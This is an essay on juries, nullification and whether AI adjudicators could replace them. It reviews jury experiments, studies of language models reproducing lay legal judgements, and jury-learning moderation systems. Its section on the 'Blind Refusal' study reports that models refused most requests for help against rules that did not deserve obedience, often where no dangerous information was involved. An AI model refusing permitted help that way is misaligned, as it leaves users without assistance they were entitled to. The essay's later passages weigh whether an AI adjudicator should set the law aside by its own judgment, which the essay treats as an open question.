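Research on lay intuitions of justice gives some support to the idea that ordinary people have views worth consulting. Paul Robinson and John Darley, in *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), asked people to assign punishments in short crime stories and compared the answers with the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft criminal code. The code punishes most attempted crimes as severely as completed ones, but the participants punished attempts less. Norman Finkel's *Commonsense Justice* (1995) reports that mock jurors resisted treating an accomplice in a fatal robbery as being as guilty as the killer, although American law often allows it.

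Lay people thus draw moral distinctions that lawmakers have left out. But the researchers found this through surveys and experiments, which supports Solomon's point that a court could learn the community's norms without a jury. A survey also includes many more people than a jury, which matters because people in a community disagree and a verdict can depend on who sits on the jury.

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, tested the effect of race with 29 mock juries of six people. Fourteen were all-White and 15 were mixed, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006). Each mixed jury had four White and two Black members, because a single Black juror might have felt too isolated to speak up. Most of the participants were on real jury duty in Michigan. They watched a 30-minute video of the trial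 of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting two White victims. Neither victim could identify the attacker's face, and the forensic evidence was consistent with the defendant but not conclusive.

Each participant privately gave a verdict before any discussion. In the all-White juries, 50.5 percent of jurors voted guilty, compared with 30.7 percent in the mixed ones. Black jurors' votes account for only part of this difference, because White jurors in mixed juries voted guilty just 33.8 percent of the time. The mere presence of Black jurors seems to have changed how White jurors saw the case. Written questions about racism before the trial had a similar effect, lowering the share of guilty votes from 47.1 to 34.4 percent.

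During deliberations, White jurors in mixed groups cited more facts from the case, made fewer errors and were more willing to discuss racism. The two kinds of jury still reached similar verdicts, according to The Brown Daily Herald, but 29 juries are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The participants also knew that their decision would send nobody to prison, a drawback Sommers acknowledged in Tufts Journal's *Informed decisions*.

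Real trials in Florida avoid that problem. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) used the largely random day-to-day changes in the pool of people summoned for jury service. Juries from all-White pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than White defendants. When the pool had at least one Black member, the gap disappeared, even though that person did not necessarily end up on the jury. One person in the pool may affect who else gets a seat, because a lawyer who uses a strike to remove that person has one fewer strike to use on the others.

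Both studies concern guilt, which is mostly a question of fact, so they do not measure community conscience directly. But if the make-up of the group affects how jurors read disputed evidence, it probably also affects what they call reasonable. A jury from an all-White pool may know the norms of one part of the community well, but apply them to someone from another part whose norms it understands poorly.

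Juries are also a poor way of telling officials what the community thinks. The judges in the haystack case could learn from the verdict that one jury blamed Menlove, but not whether it was the warnings, the distance or the useless chimney that mattered. Lawyers can learn something from a long series of similar verdicts, and they use what they learn to settle other cases. But as Arbel points out, the cases that reach a jury are not typical, and each side's lawyers present the facts to suit their client. Jaeger found that custom mattered more than cost by changing one fact at a time, which no real trial allows.

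### Models that reproduce lay judgements

Arbel repeated three published experiments with language models in place of people to test whether the models judge reasonableness as lay people do. Each answer came from a fresh session with no memory of the others, so a model could not compare two versions of a story and guess which difference the researcher was testing. In the main runs, the models played people with a given age, race, income, politics and personality.

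One experiment was Jaeger's. In another, by the law professor Roseanna Sommers (not the Sommers of the jury study), a customer makes a purchase only to earn reward points. The clerk lies about the product in one version, calling a camera a bicycle, and about the points in the other. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer had consented more in that version.

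| Measure | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added negligence when the precaution was common (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Added negligence when the precaution was worth its cost | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| How much the lie about the product mattered (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Consent after the lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
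| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

The models reproduced the direction of every difference, but often not its size. Custom affected their negligence ratings about twice as much as it affected people's, and cost affected them about four times as much. The models also found far less consent than people did in both versions of the purchase. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters. A court that needs a yes or no would have to use them carefully, because a model that exaggerates the importance of custom could get a close case wrong.

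In the third experiment, a company promised a consumer there would be no fee but put a fee of $2.99 per payment in the small print. Lay people thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the consumer had agreed to it, and thought it unfair. All eight models put the three judgements in the same order. Five of the eight gave ratings closer to lay people's than to legally trained respondents', which is too few to rule out chance.

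Arbel argues that the models must have learned these patterns from ordinary talk, because legal textbooks teach the opposite. This is only partly convincing, because American law has long treated a lie about the essential nature of an act as especially damaging to consent, which is roughly the pattern the lay participants showed. The original studies were also available before the models' release, so their results may have been in the training data.

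Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by writing new stories. Across five experiments and 13 models, they tested how people and models apply a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to avoid noisy animals. A guest with a quiet guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and a guest with a squawking parrot does the reverse.

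In the first experiment, 115 people and four models said how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule. Some received stories already published online, and others received matching stories written after the models' training had ended. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected the answers of the people and of every model, for old and new stories alike. The researchers had expected the same results from both sets, but the people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories. A model that had only memorised the published results could not have copied this shift, because nobody had yet observed it.

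The similarity persisted in a later group of models when the researchers changed the instructions and reversed the answer scale. The median correlation between the models' average judgements and people's was about 0.91. This is strong evidence that models can recognise the purpose of a simple rule, an ability lawyers had often thought machines could not have. But "no dogs" is a much more definite rule than "take reasonable care", so these experiments are evidence of only part of what an AI adjudicator would need for a case like Menlove's.

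### Predicting a judgement and making one

Together, the two sets of experiments considerably weaken the assumption that a non-member cannot learn a community's norms. A defender of juries can still reply that predicting a judgement is different from making it. The jurors in 1837 had heard the evidence, and each had to decide how Menlove should have behaved, not estimate what most villagers would say about haystacks. A model could predict their answer perfectly without giving anyone a reason to think the answer was right.

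The reply is strongest where people would change their minds if they thought longer. In an earlier study whose data Nunes and colleagues reused, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, while those who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to its wording. A community may therefore have no single judgement for a model to predict. Its members answer differently on reflection than they do at once, and their answers might change again after they hear a whole trial and argue about it for a day. In all these experiments, lay people responded individually to short stories, whereas jurors hear a trial and deliberate together.

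When the legal question is what ordinary people think, however, a good prediction is all that a court needs. Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. Pepsico*, in which a television advertisement had offered a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. The judge dismissed the claim without a jury, ruling that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel suggests that a judge could check such an intuition against a panel of teenagers simulated by an AI model, as judges check the meaning of a word in a dictionary. The judge would have to disclose the model and its instructions so that both sides could challenge them, and would still make the decision. The model would be measured against a single judge's guess about teenagers, which is a much easier standard to beat than a jury.

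Norms also change, while a model's training stops at a certain date. Arbel warns against using models where attitudes are changing fast, since their answers would reflect what the majority used to think. Retraining shortens the delay, but courts would then need to decide how recent a model must be, and two people who did the same thing a month apart might face different versions of the model. Each new jury is drawn from the current population, so it needs no updating.

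Local differences are harder to handle. Jaeger's participants, and the models that repeated his experiment, read in the story how many people take the precaution, so the results show how models use a fact about custom, but not whether they know a particular town's customs. A local juror may know from experience whether people there clear the snow from their steps before work. Arbel accepts that simulations become less reliable as the group becomes narrower. Somebody would have to give an AI adjudicator the local facts as evidence, much as lawyers already do when they call a witness to describe a trade's practices.

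Models can also match people's average answer while understating how much people disagree. In the first experiment on rule-breaking, the typical spread of people's answers to the same question was 1.16 points on the seven-point scale. For the four models it was between 0.57 and 0.70, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. Models' answers also lean towards common views, a tendency Arbel calls their "majoritarian bent". A model's answer may correctly indicate that most people would call some behaviour reasonable without showing that a third, perhaps mostly from one group, would strongly disagree.

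### Choosing whose judgement to predict

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, tried to make that disagreement visible in a system that decides whether online comments are toxic, a word about as open to interpretation as "reasonable". Developers usually train such systems on many people's ratings, combined so that the majority view prevails. Jury learning instead predicts how each rater would score a new comment. The designer then sets the makeup of a 12-seat jury of these simulated raters by specifying, for example, how many should be women, Black or conservative.

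Each predicted juror scores the comment from 0 to 4, and the comment counts as toxic if the jury's average reaches 1. The average weights each group's predicted score by its share of the 12 seats. Because members of a group differ, the system draws 100 juries that fit the designer's specification and takes the median of their averages.

The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result. Suppose six jurors would score a comment at 0.5 and six at 1.3, for an average of 0.9, so the comment stays up. Giving one more seat to the stricter group raises the average only to 0.97, but giving it two raises the average to 1.03 and the comment comes down. A user could thus learn that the decision depended on two seats, which they could not learn from a general verdict.

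The predictions were more accurate than those of a conventional system, especially for people whose views the majority had outvoted. On the five-point scale, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black raters and from 0.90 to 0.61 for all raters. Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and 16 of the juries were usable. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries reversed about 14 percent of the conventional system's decisions, and the reversals were concentrated among the comments on which raters disagreed most.

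Jury learning records dissent but still has to produce one result, so it changes who can outvote whom without giving dissenters any more power. Its jurors also never deliberate. The system bases its predictions on scores that people gave separately, which cannot capture the effect found in the mock-jury experiment, where White jurors judged the defendant differently merely because of who was sitting with them. The people behind the predictions never see the comment, so they cannot object if the system predicts their views wrongly.

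Jury learning differs most from a court in who picks the jury. A court draws names at random and lets both sides object, but in jury learning the designer decides. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a platform could use the method to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries so that users can challenge it. Without that disclosure, a platform that wanted to remove less content could choose jurors who tolerate abuse and tell its critics that a diverse jury had decided.

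## Nullification, the power to acquit against the law

Nullification is when a jury acquits someone it believes guilty under the law. English lawyers often call this power jury equity. It goes further than stretching the word "reasonable" in a defendant's favour, because a jury that does that is still applying the law.

*Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier, 2001) describes several reasons jurors may do this. They may think the defendant had a good reason to break the law, or that the penalty is too harsh for the offence. They may object to the law itself, as American jurors did in the 1920s when they refused to convict people for selling alcohol. They may want to protest against the police or the government.

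*Conscience Acquittals*, by the barristers Weatherby and Hammad (2026), defends nullification with English examples. Nineteenth-century juries often acquitted people accused of stealing livestock to spare them from hanging. In 1985 Clive Ponting, a senior civil servant, stood trial for telling a member of parliament that ministers had misled Parliament about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The judge told the jurors that Ponting had no legal defence, but they acquitted him.

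Nobody knows how often juries nullify, since they do not explain their verdicts. The 1986 American documentary *Inside the Jury Room* gives a rare direct view of nullification by showing a real jury deliberating. The jurors acquitted a man of illegally possessing a gun because of his limited mental capacity, which the law did not accept as an excuse.

### The rules that protect the power

In 1670 two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, stood trial in London for preaching to an unlawful assembly. The judge told the jurors to convict. They refused, even after the court locked them up for two nights without food. The court then fined them for acquitting. Edward Bushell, one of the jurors, went to prison instead of paying and challenged his imprisonment before a higher court. Chief Justice Vaughan freed him and established that courts may not punish jurors for their verdict.

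Jurors can acquit against the law partly because Bushell's Case removed the threat of punishment for their verdicts. A general verdict gives no reasons, so an acquittal based on conscience looks exactly like one based on doubt. Acquittals are also usually final, which prevents the prosecutor from trying again before a more obedient jury. In 2005, the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Wang* that English judges may not order a jury to convict, however clear the evidence.

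These rules protect jurors who honestly doubt the defendant's guilt as well as those who nullify, which makes the power hard to remove. To stop nullification, a court would have to ask jurors why they acquitted, and that would put pressure on those who found the evidence weak. In 2001 Sir Robin Auld's official review of the criminal courts recommended a declaration that juries have no right to acquit in defiance of the law, but Parliament did not enact it.

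### Why judges do not tell jurors

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Sparf v. United States* (1895) that jurors must take the law from the judge. But it left in place the rules that protect jurors who ignore the judge, so American juries can still disregard the law even though they have a duty to follow it.

In *United States v. Dougherty* (1972), defendants on trial for a protest during the Vietnam War asked the judge to tell the jury about its power to acquit against the law. The judge refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Harold Leventhal accepted that the power exists and praised some of its past uses. He compared it to police tolerance of drivers who go slightly over a limit of 65. If the state raised the limit to the speed they actually drive, they would soon exceed the new limit too. Leventhal thought that jurors would ignore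 the law too often if a judge told them they could, and that it would be unfair to burden every jury with making law. In dissent, David Bazelon expected jurors to use the power sensibly and not to free defendants who seemed truly dangerous.

Leventhal assumed that jurors already knew about their power from informal sources such as the news. But Horowitz, Kerr and Niedermeier cite a survey in New York City in which no more than 5 percent of adults eligible for jury service knew of it. In another survey, three-quarters of respondents said they would do what they thought right whatever the judge told them. Not telling jurors about the power therefore doesn't stop nullification, but it may make the outcome depend on whether a jury happens to include people bold enough to defy a judge.

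A jury less confident of its power to acquit against the law may ask the judge for permission. *How do you want to be judged?* (lizsmithpage75, 2025), a documentary maker's blog post, describes jurors in Leeds who sent the judge a note saying they were struggling with the case as a matter of conscience. The judge answered that they had sworn to try it on the evidence, not their conscience, and the jury convicted.

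English law on who may tell jurors about this power became clearer after a protest in March 2023. Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside a London court just before a group of climate protesters went on trial. She held a placard telling jurors that they had an "absolute right" to follow their conscience and acquit. The next day the trial judge told the jury that such signs were wrong about the law, and that jurors who were sure of guilt had to convict.

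The Solicitor General, one of the government's senior lawyers, asked the High Court for permission to prosecute Warner for contempt of court, meaning interference with justice. The judge, Saini (2024), refused in *HM Solicitor General v Warner*, finding that Warner had stood quietly, spoken to no jurors about the case and stated a legal principle accurately. Jurors at the Old Bailey walk past a plaque that honours Bushell and his fellow jurors in similar words. The Solicitor General's barrister argued that juries have a power, not a right, to acquit on conscience, but Saini thought the distinction made no difference to Warner's case.

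The lawyers on both sides agreed, however, that nobody taking part in a trial may tell the jury about jury equity, so the defendant's barrister may not mention it to jurors even though a stranger on the pavement may.

Rajiv Menon, a senior barrister, has faced contempt proceedings over that restriction. He defended Charlotte Head, who admitted deliberately damaging property at an arms company's factory in Bristol but said she was trying to destroy weapons that would be used unlawfully in Gaza. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence and ordered the barristers not to mention jury equity. According to the judge's own account, *Re Rajiv Menon KC* (Johnson, 2026), Menon then quoted the Old Bailey plaque in his closing speech and told the jurors six times that a judge may not direct them to convict.

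Johnson ruled that the speech broke the order and told the jurors to disregard parts of it. Although Head had admitted every fact they had to decide on the criminal damage charge, they could not agree on a verdict. Some may have followed their conscience, but a hung jury gives no reasons either.

Menon denies that he broke the order deliberately, and the dispute has since been mostly about procedure. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal's *In the matter of contempt proceedings against Rajiv Menon KC* (2026) held that the High Court could not hear the allegation unless the Attorney General applied. Johnson then found that there was a case to answer and passed the matter to another judge. Legal Futures' *Menon contempt hearing stayed for jurisdiction challenge* (2026) reports that in July the Court of Appeal postponed the hearing so that the High Court could first decide whether it had the power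 to hold it. Menon was still facing proceedings in September, when Rose's *Lawyers stage Old Bailey protest in support of contempt KC* (2026) described a silent protest by more than 100 lawyers.

### Fugitive slaves and Emmett Till

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, even in American states that had abolished it. Congress kept juries out of the hearings on whether to send a captured person back. An official decided, and earned ten dollars for sending the person into slavery but five for setting the person free. The government still needed a jury, however, to punish people who helped fugitives. When a crowd in Boston rescued Shadrach Minkins from a courtroom in 1851, prosecutors tried several of the rescuers and convicted none. Conviction rates under the Act were low across the Northern states, which is one reason historians believe juries there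 nullified it.

Southern juries used the same protections to free white men who had attacked or killed Black people. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. The men later described the killing to a magazine that paid them for the story, but the state could not try them for the murder again because their acquittal was final.

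Even that verdict may not have been nullification in the strict sense. The foreman said that the prosecution had failed to prove that the body was Till's. The jurors may have truly doubted that it was and been mistaken about the facts, or they may have freed two men they knew to be killers. No one can tell which from a general verdict.

Clay Conrad, a defender of nullification whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, puts more of the blame for such acquittals on the prosecutors, judges and governors who ran the Southern courts. He is partly right, since officials kept Black citizens off the juries, and a jury drawn from the whole county might have convicted. But a more representative jury would only have made such verdicts less likely. No procedural rule could have protected the jurors in Boston without also protecting those in Mississippi, because the protection depends on nobody asking jurors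 for their reasons.

The power also protects people unequally. A defendant facing an unjust law benefits from a jury that can refuse to convict, but a crime victim needs a jury that will apply the law. In the South, acquittals denied Black people the protection of murder laws.

Some juries depart from the law in the other direction and convict out of prejudice. Courts can at least correct some of those verdicts, because a convicted defendant can appeal.

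### Mock juries that knew about their power

Leventhal and Bazelon disagreed about how jurors would behave if a judge told them they could acquit against the law. The psychologist Irwin Horowitz tested this in 1985 with 45 six-person mock juries, as he and his colleagues describe. Each jury saw one of three trials, all with strong evidence of guilt. The defendants were a robber who had killed a grocer, a drunk driver who had killed one person and badly injured another, and a nurse who had ended the life of a patient dying of cancer.

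Each jury also received one of three instructions. The first was a standard Ohio instruction that did not mention nullification. The second came from Maryland, one of the few states whose law provided for nullification, and told jurors that the law was not binding on them. The third, the most explicit, told jurors that they had the final authority to decide whether to apply the law, that they should consider the community's feelings and their own conscience, and that nothing would stop them from acquitting if the law would produce an unjust result.

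Juries that received the explicit instruction were more lenient towards the nurse and harsher towards the drunk driver. The instruction made no difference in the robbery case, and the Maryland instruction made no difference in any case. Jurors given the explicit instruction also spent less time discussing the evidence and more time discussing their own experiences. However, the 45 juries were divided among nine combinations of instruction and case, and five juries per combination is too few to detect small effects.

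The drunk driver result is awkward for advocates of nullification, who defend it as a form of mercy. Some jurors seem to have concluded that if they could ignore the law, they could also be stricter than it.

*Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, 1988) followed this up with 144 six-person juries. Each judged a drunk driver, a nurse in a similar mercy killing, or a man accused of illegally possessing a weapon in a case based on the documentary. In some trials the judge told the jury about nullification, in others the defence lawyer asked for it, and in some the prosecutor replied that jurors must follow the law whatever their feelings. Juries that heard about nullification from either the judge or the defence were more lenient towards the nurse and the man with the weapon, but again harsher towards the drunk driver. The prosecutor's reply weakened both effects, so letting the two sides argue about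 nullification in court may limit it better than not mentioning it to jurors.

Keith Niedermeier, Horowitz and Norbert Kerr then tested the fear that such instructions would lead jurors to act on their prejudices. In three of their four experiments, mock jurors considered the case of a doctor who had knowingly given a patient blood unscreened for HIV. The patient later died of AIDS. A tornado had cut off the hospital, the patient needed blood at once, and the doctor had no other supply. Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew they could nullify.

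The researchers also varied details that should not have affected the verdict, including the doctor's sex, nationality and rank. Some of these biased the jurors, who judged a female doctor more harshly than a male one, for example. The nullification instruction strengthened only one of these biases, individual jurors' preference for a senior doctor over a junior one, and this effect did not appear when juries deliberated. In the fourth experiment, about an assault outside a bar, mock jurors were more likely to find a defendant guilty if he had a Hispanic name, and the instruction did not significantly change that bias.

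Jurors were also less willing to convict the doctor when the penalty was 25 years in prison than when it was a $500 fine. American judges usually do not tell jurors what sentence a conviction carries, so real jurors often lack information that could make them more lenient.

A later review, also called *Jury Nullification* (Horowitz, 2008), concluded that most research still showed jurors using the power carefully, but that their verdicts could become "chaotic" when researchers added emotionally biasing information. In an experiment on physician-assisted suicide, nullification instructions strengthened the influence of jurors' existing views on euthanasia. That result is harder to call a failure, since an instruction to follow one's conscience should make people's moral views matter more.

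On the whole, these experiments support Bazelon more than Leventhal. But the participants knew they were not deciding anyone's fate, and none of the experiments recreated the pressure a Mississippi juror in 1955 would have felt from his neighbours.

Juries also get around rules they dislike without openly defying them. Horowitz and two colleagues gave mock juries a case in which a defective part made a car explode, killing a woman. The car maker had repeatedly tried to contact the owners to replace the part, so the owners were partly to blame. When the law allowed damages in proportion to blame, juries put about 40 percent of the blame on the owners, and no jury found them blameless. When the law denied all damages to anyone who shared the blame, 45 percent of juries found the owners completely blameless. Among the remaining juries, 55 percent awarded damages anyway.

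This was a civil case, so it could not end in an acquittal, but the same thing can happen in a criminal trial. Jurors who want to spare a defendant can persuade themselves that the evidence is weak. Nullification then looks like fact-finding, perhaps even to them, and a researcher who counts only open refusals to apply the law will miss it.

### Whether AI adjudicators would refuse to apply an unjust rule

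Legislators cannot foresee every case, so even a good law will sometimes punish people who do not deserve it. A jury that can acquit without giving reasons will correct some of these mistakes. If AI adjudicators only apply the law, replacing juries with them would remove that correction.

When a rule's wording covers someone whom its purpose does not, like the restaurant guest with the guide dog, judges and language models can both take account of the purpose, so nullification isn't needed. Nullification matters when both the wording and the purpose of a law count against the defendant. Ponting, for example, had leaked, and the law he broke was meant to stop officials from leaking.

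Other people can also show mercy. A prosecutor can drop a case, a judge may be able to give a light sentence, and a president or governor can grant a pardon. In a discussion reported by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US federal judge Richard Sullivan argued that clemency belongs mainly to the executive. His colleague Stephanos Bibas wanted the community's views about forgiveness to count for more, and criticised a system in which mandatory sentences leave mercy to prosecutors negotiating guilty pleas.

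Sullivan's arrangement works badly when the executive has an interest in the conviction. The government that prosecuted Ponting was the one he had embarrassed, so it was unlikely to pardon him. A judge is more independent but has to give reasons, and an appeal court would overturn a judgment that found a defendant guilty under the law but acquitted him because the law was unjust. Jurors can acquit on that ground only because they don't give reasons for their verdict.

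Indirect evidence suggests that AI adjudicators would apply the law even when it is unjust. GPT-5 followed the legal rule every time in Posner and Saran's accident case. UNC School of Law reported that law professor Eisha Jain, at the University of North Carolina's mock trial, doubted that the AI jurors could recognize nullification as an option. Neither the accident case nor the mock trial tested a model on a law that could reasonably be considered unjust.

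Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) came closer in *Blind Refusal*, which tested whether language models help users break rules that do not deserve obedience. Gemini 3 Pro generated 1,290 requests, each from a user who described a rule and asked for help getting round it. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, such as governments, landlords, schools and employers. Some rules were just and served as controls. In the other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was bad, somebody applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One user was a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government.

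The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer contained practical help, without knowing which model had written it. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgements and almost always agreed about whether the model had helped.

The models refused in 75.4 percent of responses where the rule did not deserve compliance, counting answers that offered sympathy or suggested a legal complaint but did not help with the request. They helped in only 4.2 percent of responses where the rule was just, so they distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules. The refusals were partly due to requests that called for dangerous information, but the models still refused 59.6 percent of the time when a helpful answer required none.

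The models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5 percent of the responses about bad rules. More than half of the refusals included such a discussion, so a model could recognise that a rule was questionable and still decline to help. The true share is probably lower, because the human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with this kind of reasoning too often.

The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with roughly 8 to 11 percent of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent, but it was more permissive overall and also helped with a third of the requests to evade just rules. Pattison and colleagues found no model that reliably helped against bad rules while upholding good ones.

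None of this measures verdicts, because helping someone break a rule is different from declining to punish someone who has already broken it. A juror might acquit the nurse in Horowitz's experiment but refuse to help another nurse plan a killing. A model also has only the user's account and cannot check whether the landlord is as unfair as the user says, while a juror has heard both sides present evidence. Caution is therefore more reasonable in a chatbot than in a jury. Newer models released since the test may also behave differently.

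The study weakens the explanation that an AI adjudicator might not nullify because it can't see what is wrong with a rule. Many of these models could discuss a rule's flaws, so their reluctance came at least partly from a disposition to refuse. Developers can train that disposition differently, though whether they should is a harder question.

### Building an AI that can nullify

Suppose that 100 nurses commit very similar mercy killings, and that three juries in ten would acquit. About 30 nurses go free, and the law against murder stays as it was because an acquittal sets no precedent. If a single model decides all 100 cases and treats them the same way, it will acquit every nurse or none. A policy of acquitting them all would make mercy killing legal in practice, and the model's developers, whom nobody elected to change the law, would have chosen that policy.

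Uniform treatment has advantages, since the 70 nurses whom the juries convicted could fairly complain that others did the same thing and went free. Programming the model to acquit 30 percent of the nurses at random would match the juries' acquittal rate, but nobody would have decided that the acquitted nurses deserved mercy. The objection to a nullifying AI is therefore more about who has the authority to make exceptions than about consistency.

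A defender of such a system can reply that its policy could at least be inspected. The developer could publish the circumstances in which the model sets the law aside. Auditors could test the model on thousands of invented cases, changing only the race of the killer or the victim, to see whether it favours one group. These tests could reveal a biased policy before it affected a real case. Nobody could test the jury that tried Emmett Till's killers this way, and reformers had to infer the bias of Southern juries from years of acquittals.

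But publishing the policy brings back Leventhal's problem with the speed limit. If everyone can read when the model will acquit, people can plan their conduct around the exception. The published policy then works as a rule, and in a democracy the legislature should approve it. Once it does, a model that follows the policy is applying the law and no longer nullifying it.

That would work well for oversights, such as a blood-screening law that makes no allowance for tornadoes. It would not help when lawmakers intend the injustice. The Congress that passed the Fugitive Slave Act would never have approved an exception for people who rescued fugitives. Juries could resist such a law because they did not need lawmakers' permission.

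An AI adjudicator would also lack the protection that Bushell won for jurors. No judge may fine jurors for an unwelcome acquittal, but whoever controls a model can retrain it, change its instructions or replace it. A government that dislikes the model's verdicts could therefore get the opposite verdict in later cases.

A more modest design would let the AI refuse to decide a case but not acquit. The AI would flag cases where the rule seemed to produce an injustice and pass them to people with authority to show mercy. *Blind Refusal* suggests that current models could spot many obvious cases, but it tested only rules meant to be clearly just or clearly unjust, and performance on disputed rules remains unknown. The developer would still influence which cases people saw, but would not decide them.

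### Automatic enforcement and the occasions for mercy

Governments bypassed disobedient juries long before computers. When juries in colonial America acquitted smugglers and made British naval officers pay damages, Britain moved smuggling cases to admiralty courts, which had no juries. Automatic enforcement can have the same effect without anyone intending it, because fewer cases reach a person who could refuse to apply the law.

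A police officer who stops a speeding driver taking a woman in labour to hospital can let the driver go. If the officer doesn't, a prosecutor can drop the case, or a court may be lenient. A speed camera triggers a penalty for the car's owner whatever the reason for speeding. The owner can usually contest the penalty, but that takes effort, and many people will pay a small fine instead.

Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, warn that AI could extend this kind of enforcement to much more of the law. A "microdirective", a term they take from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, is an instruction to a particular person about what the law requires in a particular situation, such as how fast to drive on this road now. Their closest present-day example is the automated copyright notice, in which software finds online material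 that seems to infringe and sends the platform a demand to remove it or show that it is lawful.

Microdirectives could remove opportunities for mercy in two ways. If a system detects every breach and issues the penalty itself, no officer or prosecutor decides whether to pursue the case. And if people obey the instructions, or a machine physically prevents them from disobeying, there is no offence to try. Penn and Mead, for example, would not have come before Bushell's jury if a system had kept them from preaching.

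Very specific rules could also reduce the need for mercy. A general speed limit treats a driver on the way to hospital like any other, but a microdirective could give that driver a higher limit. Everyone in the same position would then get the exception, including people whom a prejudiced officer would have fined. Prejudice often makes human mercy unfair, as it did when jurors acquitted Till's killers.

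This defence works only for exceptions that the system's designers thought of or that its AI can recognise in time. It also assumes that the people affected can challenge a bad instruction. Penney and Schneier doubt this, because a system might issue so many directives, based on such complex reasoning, that a defendant could not find or understand the relevant ones. They also worry that people who receive personal legal warnings will avoid lawful speech and conduct. They would restrict automated enforcement to areas such as routine administration, where fundamental rights are not at risk.

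Even there, a small fine can be serious for someone who cannot pay it. A right to appeal to a person who can cancel the fine would restore one chance for mercy, as long as appealing costs less than the fine.

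## The distributed veto

A motorist who contests an automatic fine may need to persuade only one official, whereas a prosecutor seeking a conviction from an American jury has to persuade twelve people and cannot promote them, sack them or cut their pay.

Trial jurors are hard to control because there are many of them and they serve too briefly for anyone to gain leverage over them. Courts draw their names shortly before the trial, so a briber cannot know in advance whom to pay. Jurors also do not work for the state, and they return to their ordinary jobs whatever they decide.

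Officials are easier to replace than jurors. Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, had doubts about charging James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, both opponents of President Trump. Siebert left under pressure from Trump in September 2025, and his successor took the Comey case to a grand jury within days. The grand jurors approved two of the three charges, and Trump could not have dismissed them for refusing the third.

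Bribery is still possible once a trial has begun. In 1987 a juror at the New York trial of the mafia boss John Gotti sold his vote for $60,000, and the jury acquitted Gotti. Where verdicts must be unanimous, one corrupt juror can prevent a conviction but cannot produce one, so it is much cheaper to bribe jurors to escape punishment than to have an enemy punished. Parliament allowed majority verdicts in England and Wales in 1967 largely because it feared that criminals were bribing or threatening individual jurors.

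Jurors can stop an American prosecution in three ways, which need different numbers of people.

| Outcome | Who must refuse | What the prosecutor can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hung trial jury | One juror | Retry the case before a new jury |
| Acquittal | Every juror | Almost nothing |
| Federal no bill | Enough grand jurors to leave fewer than 12 votes for the charge: 5 if 16 attend, 12 if 23 attend | Ask another grand jury |

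A lone juror can therefore delay a punishment but not rule it out. To protect the defendant permanently, that juror has to persuade the other eleven to acquit.

### Unanimity, hung juries and jury size

In 2016 a Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two. In 48 other states, that vote would have meant a hung jury. Louisiana had given up unanimity at a convention in 1898 whose leaders openly aimed at white supremacy. The federal constitution stopped them from banning Black jurors outright, but the new rule required only nine votes out of twelve, so white jurors could outvote up to three Black ones. Louisiana later raised the requirement to ten. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction and required unanimity for serious crimes in every state.

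Requiring unanimity hinders prosecutors less than one might expect. In the 1950s trials that Kalven and Zeisel studied, 5.6 percent of juries hung in states that required unanimity and 3.1 percent in states that accepted majority verdicts. A 2002 study by the National Center for State Courts found an average hung-jury rate of 6.2 percent in 30 large urban areas.

The law lets a single juror veto a verdict, but most jurors who are alone against eleven give in, so one stubborn person rarely causes a hung jury. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first votes of 225 juries and found that the initial majority nearly always prevailed. They concluded that a jury was likely to hang only if four or five members disagreed with the rest at the start.

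Unanimity may matter more for how jurors argue than for how often juries hang. In the early 1980s Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries and required 12, 10 or 8 votes for a verdict. Juries that needed fewer votes voted earlier and stopped soon after reaching the required number. Jurors in small minorities on these juries also spoke less, presumably because the others didn't need their votes.

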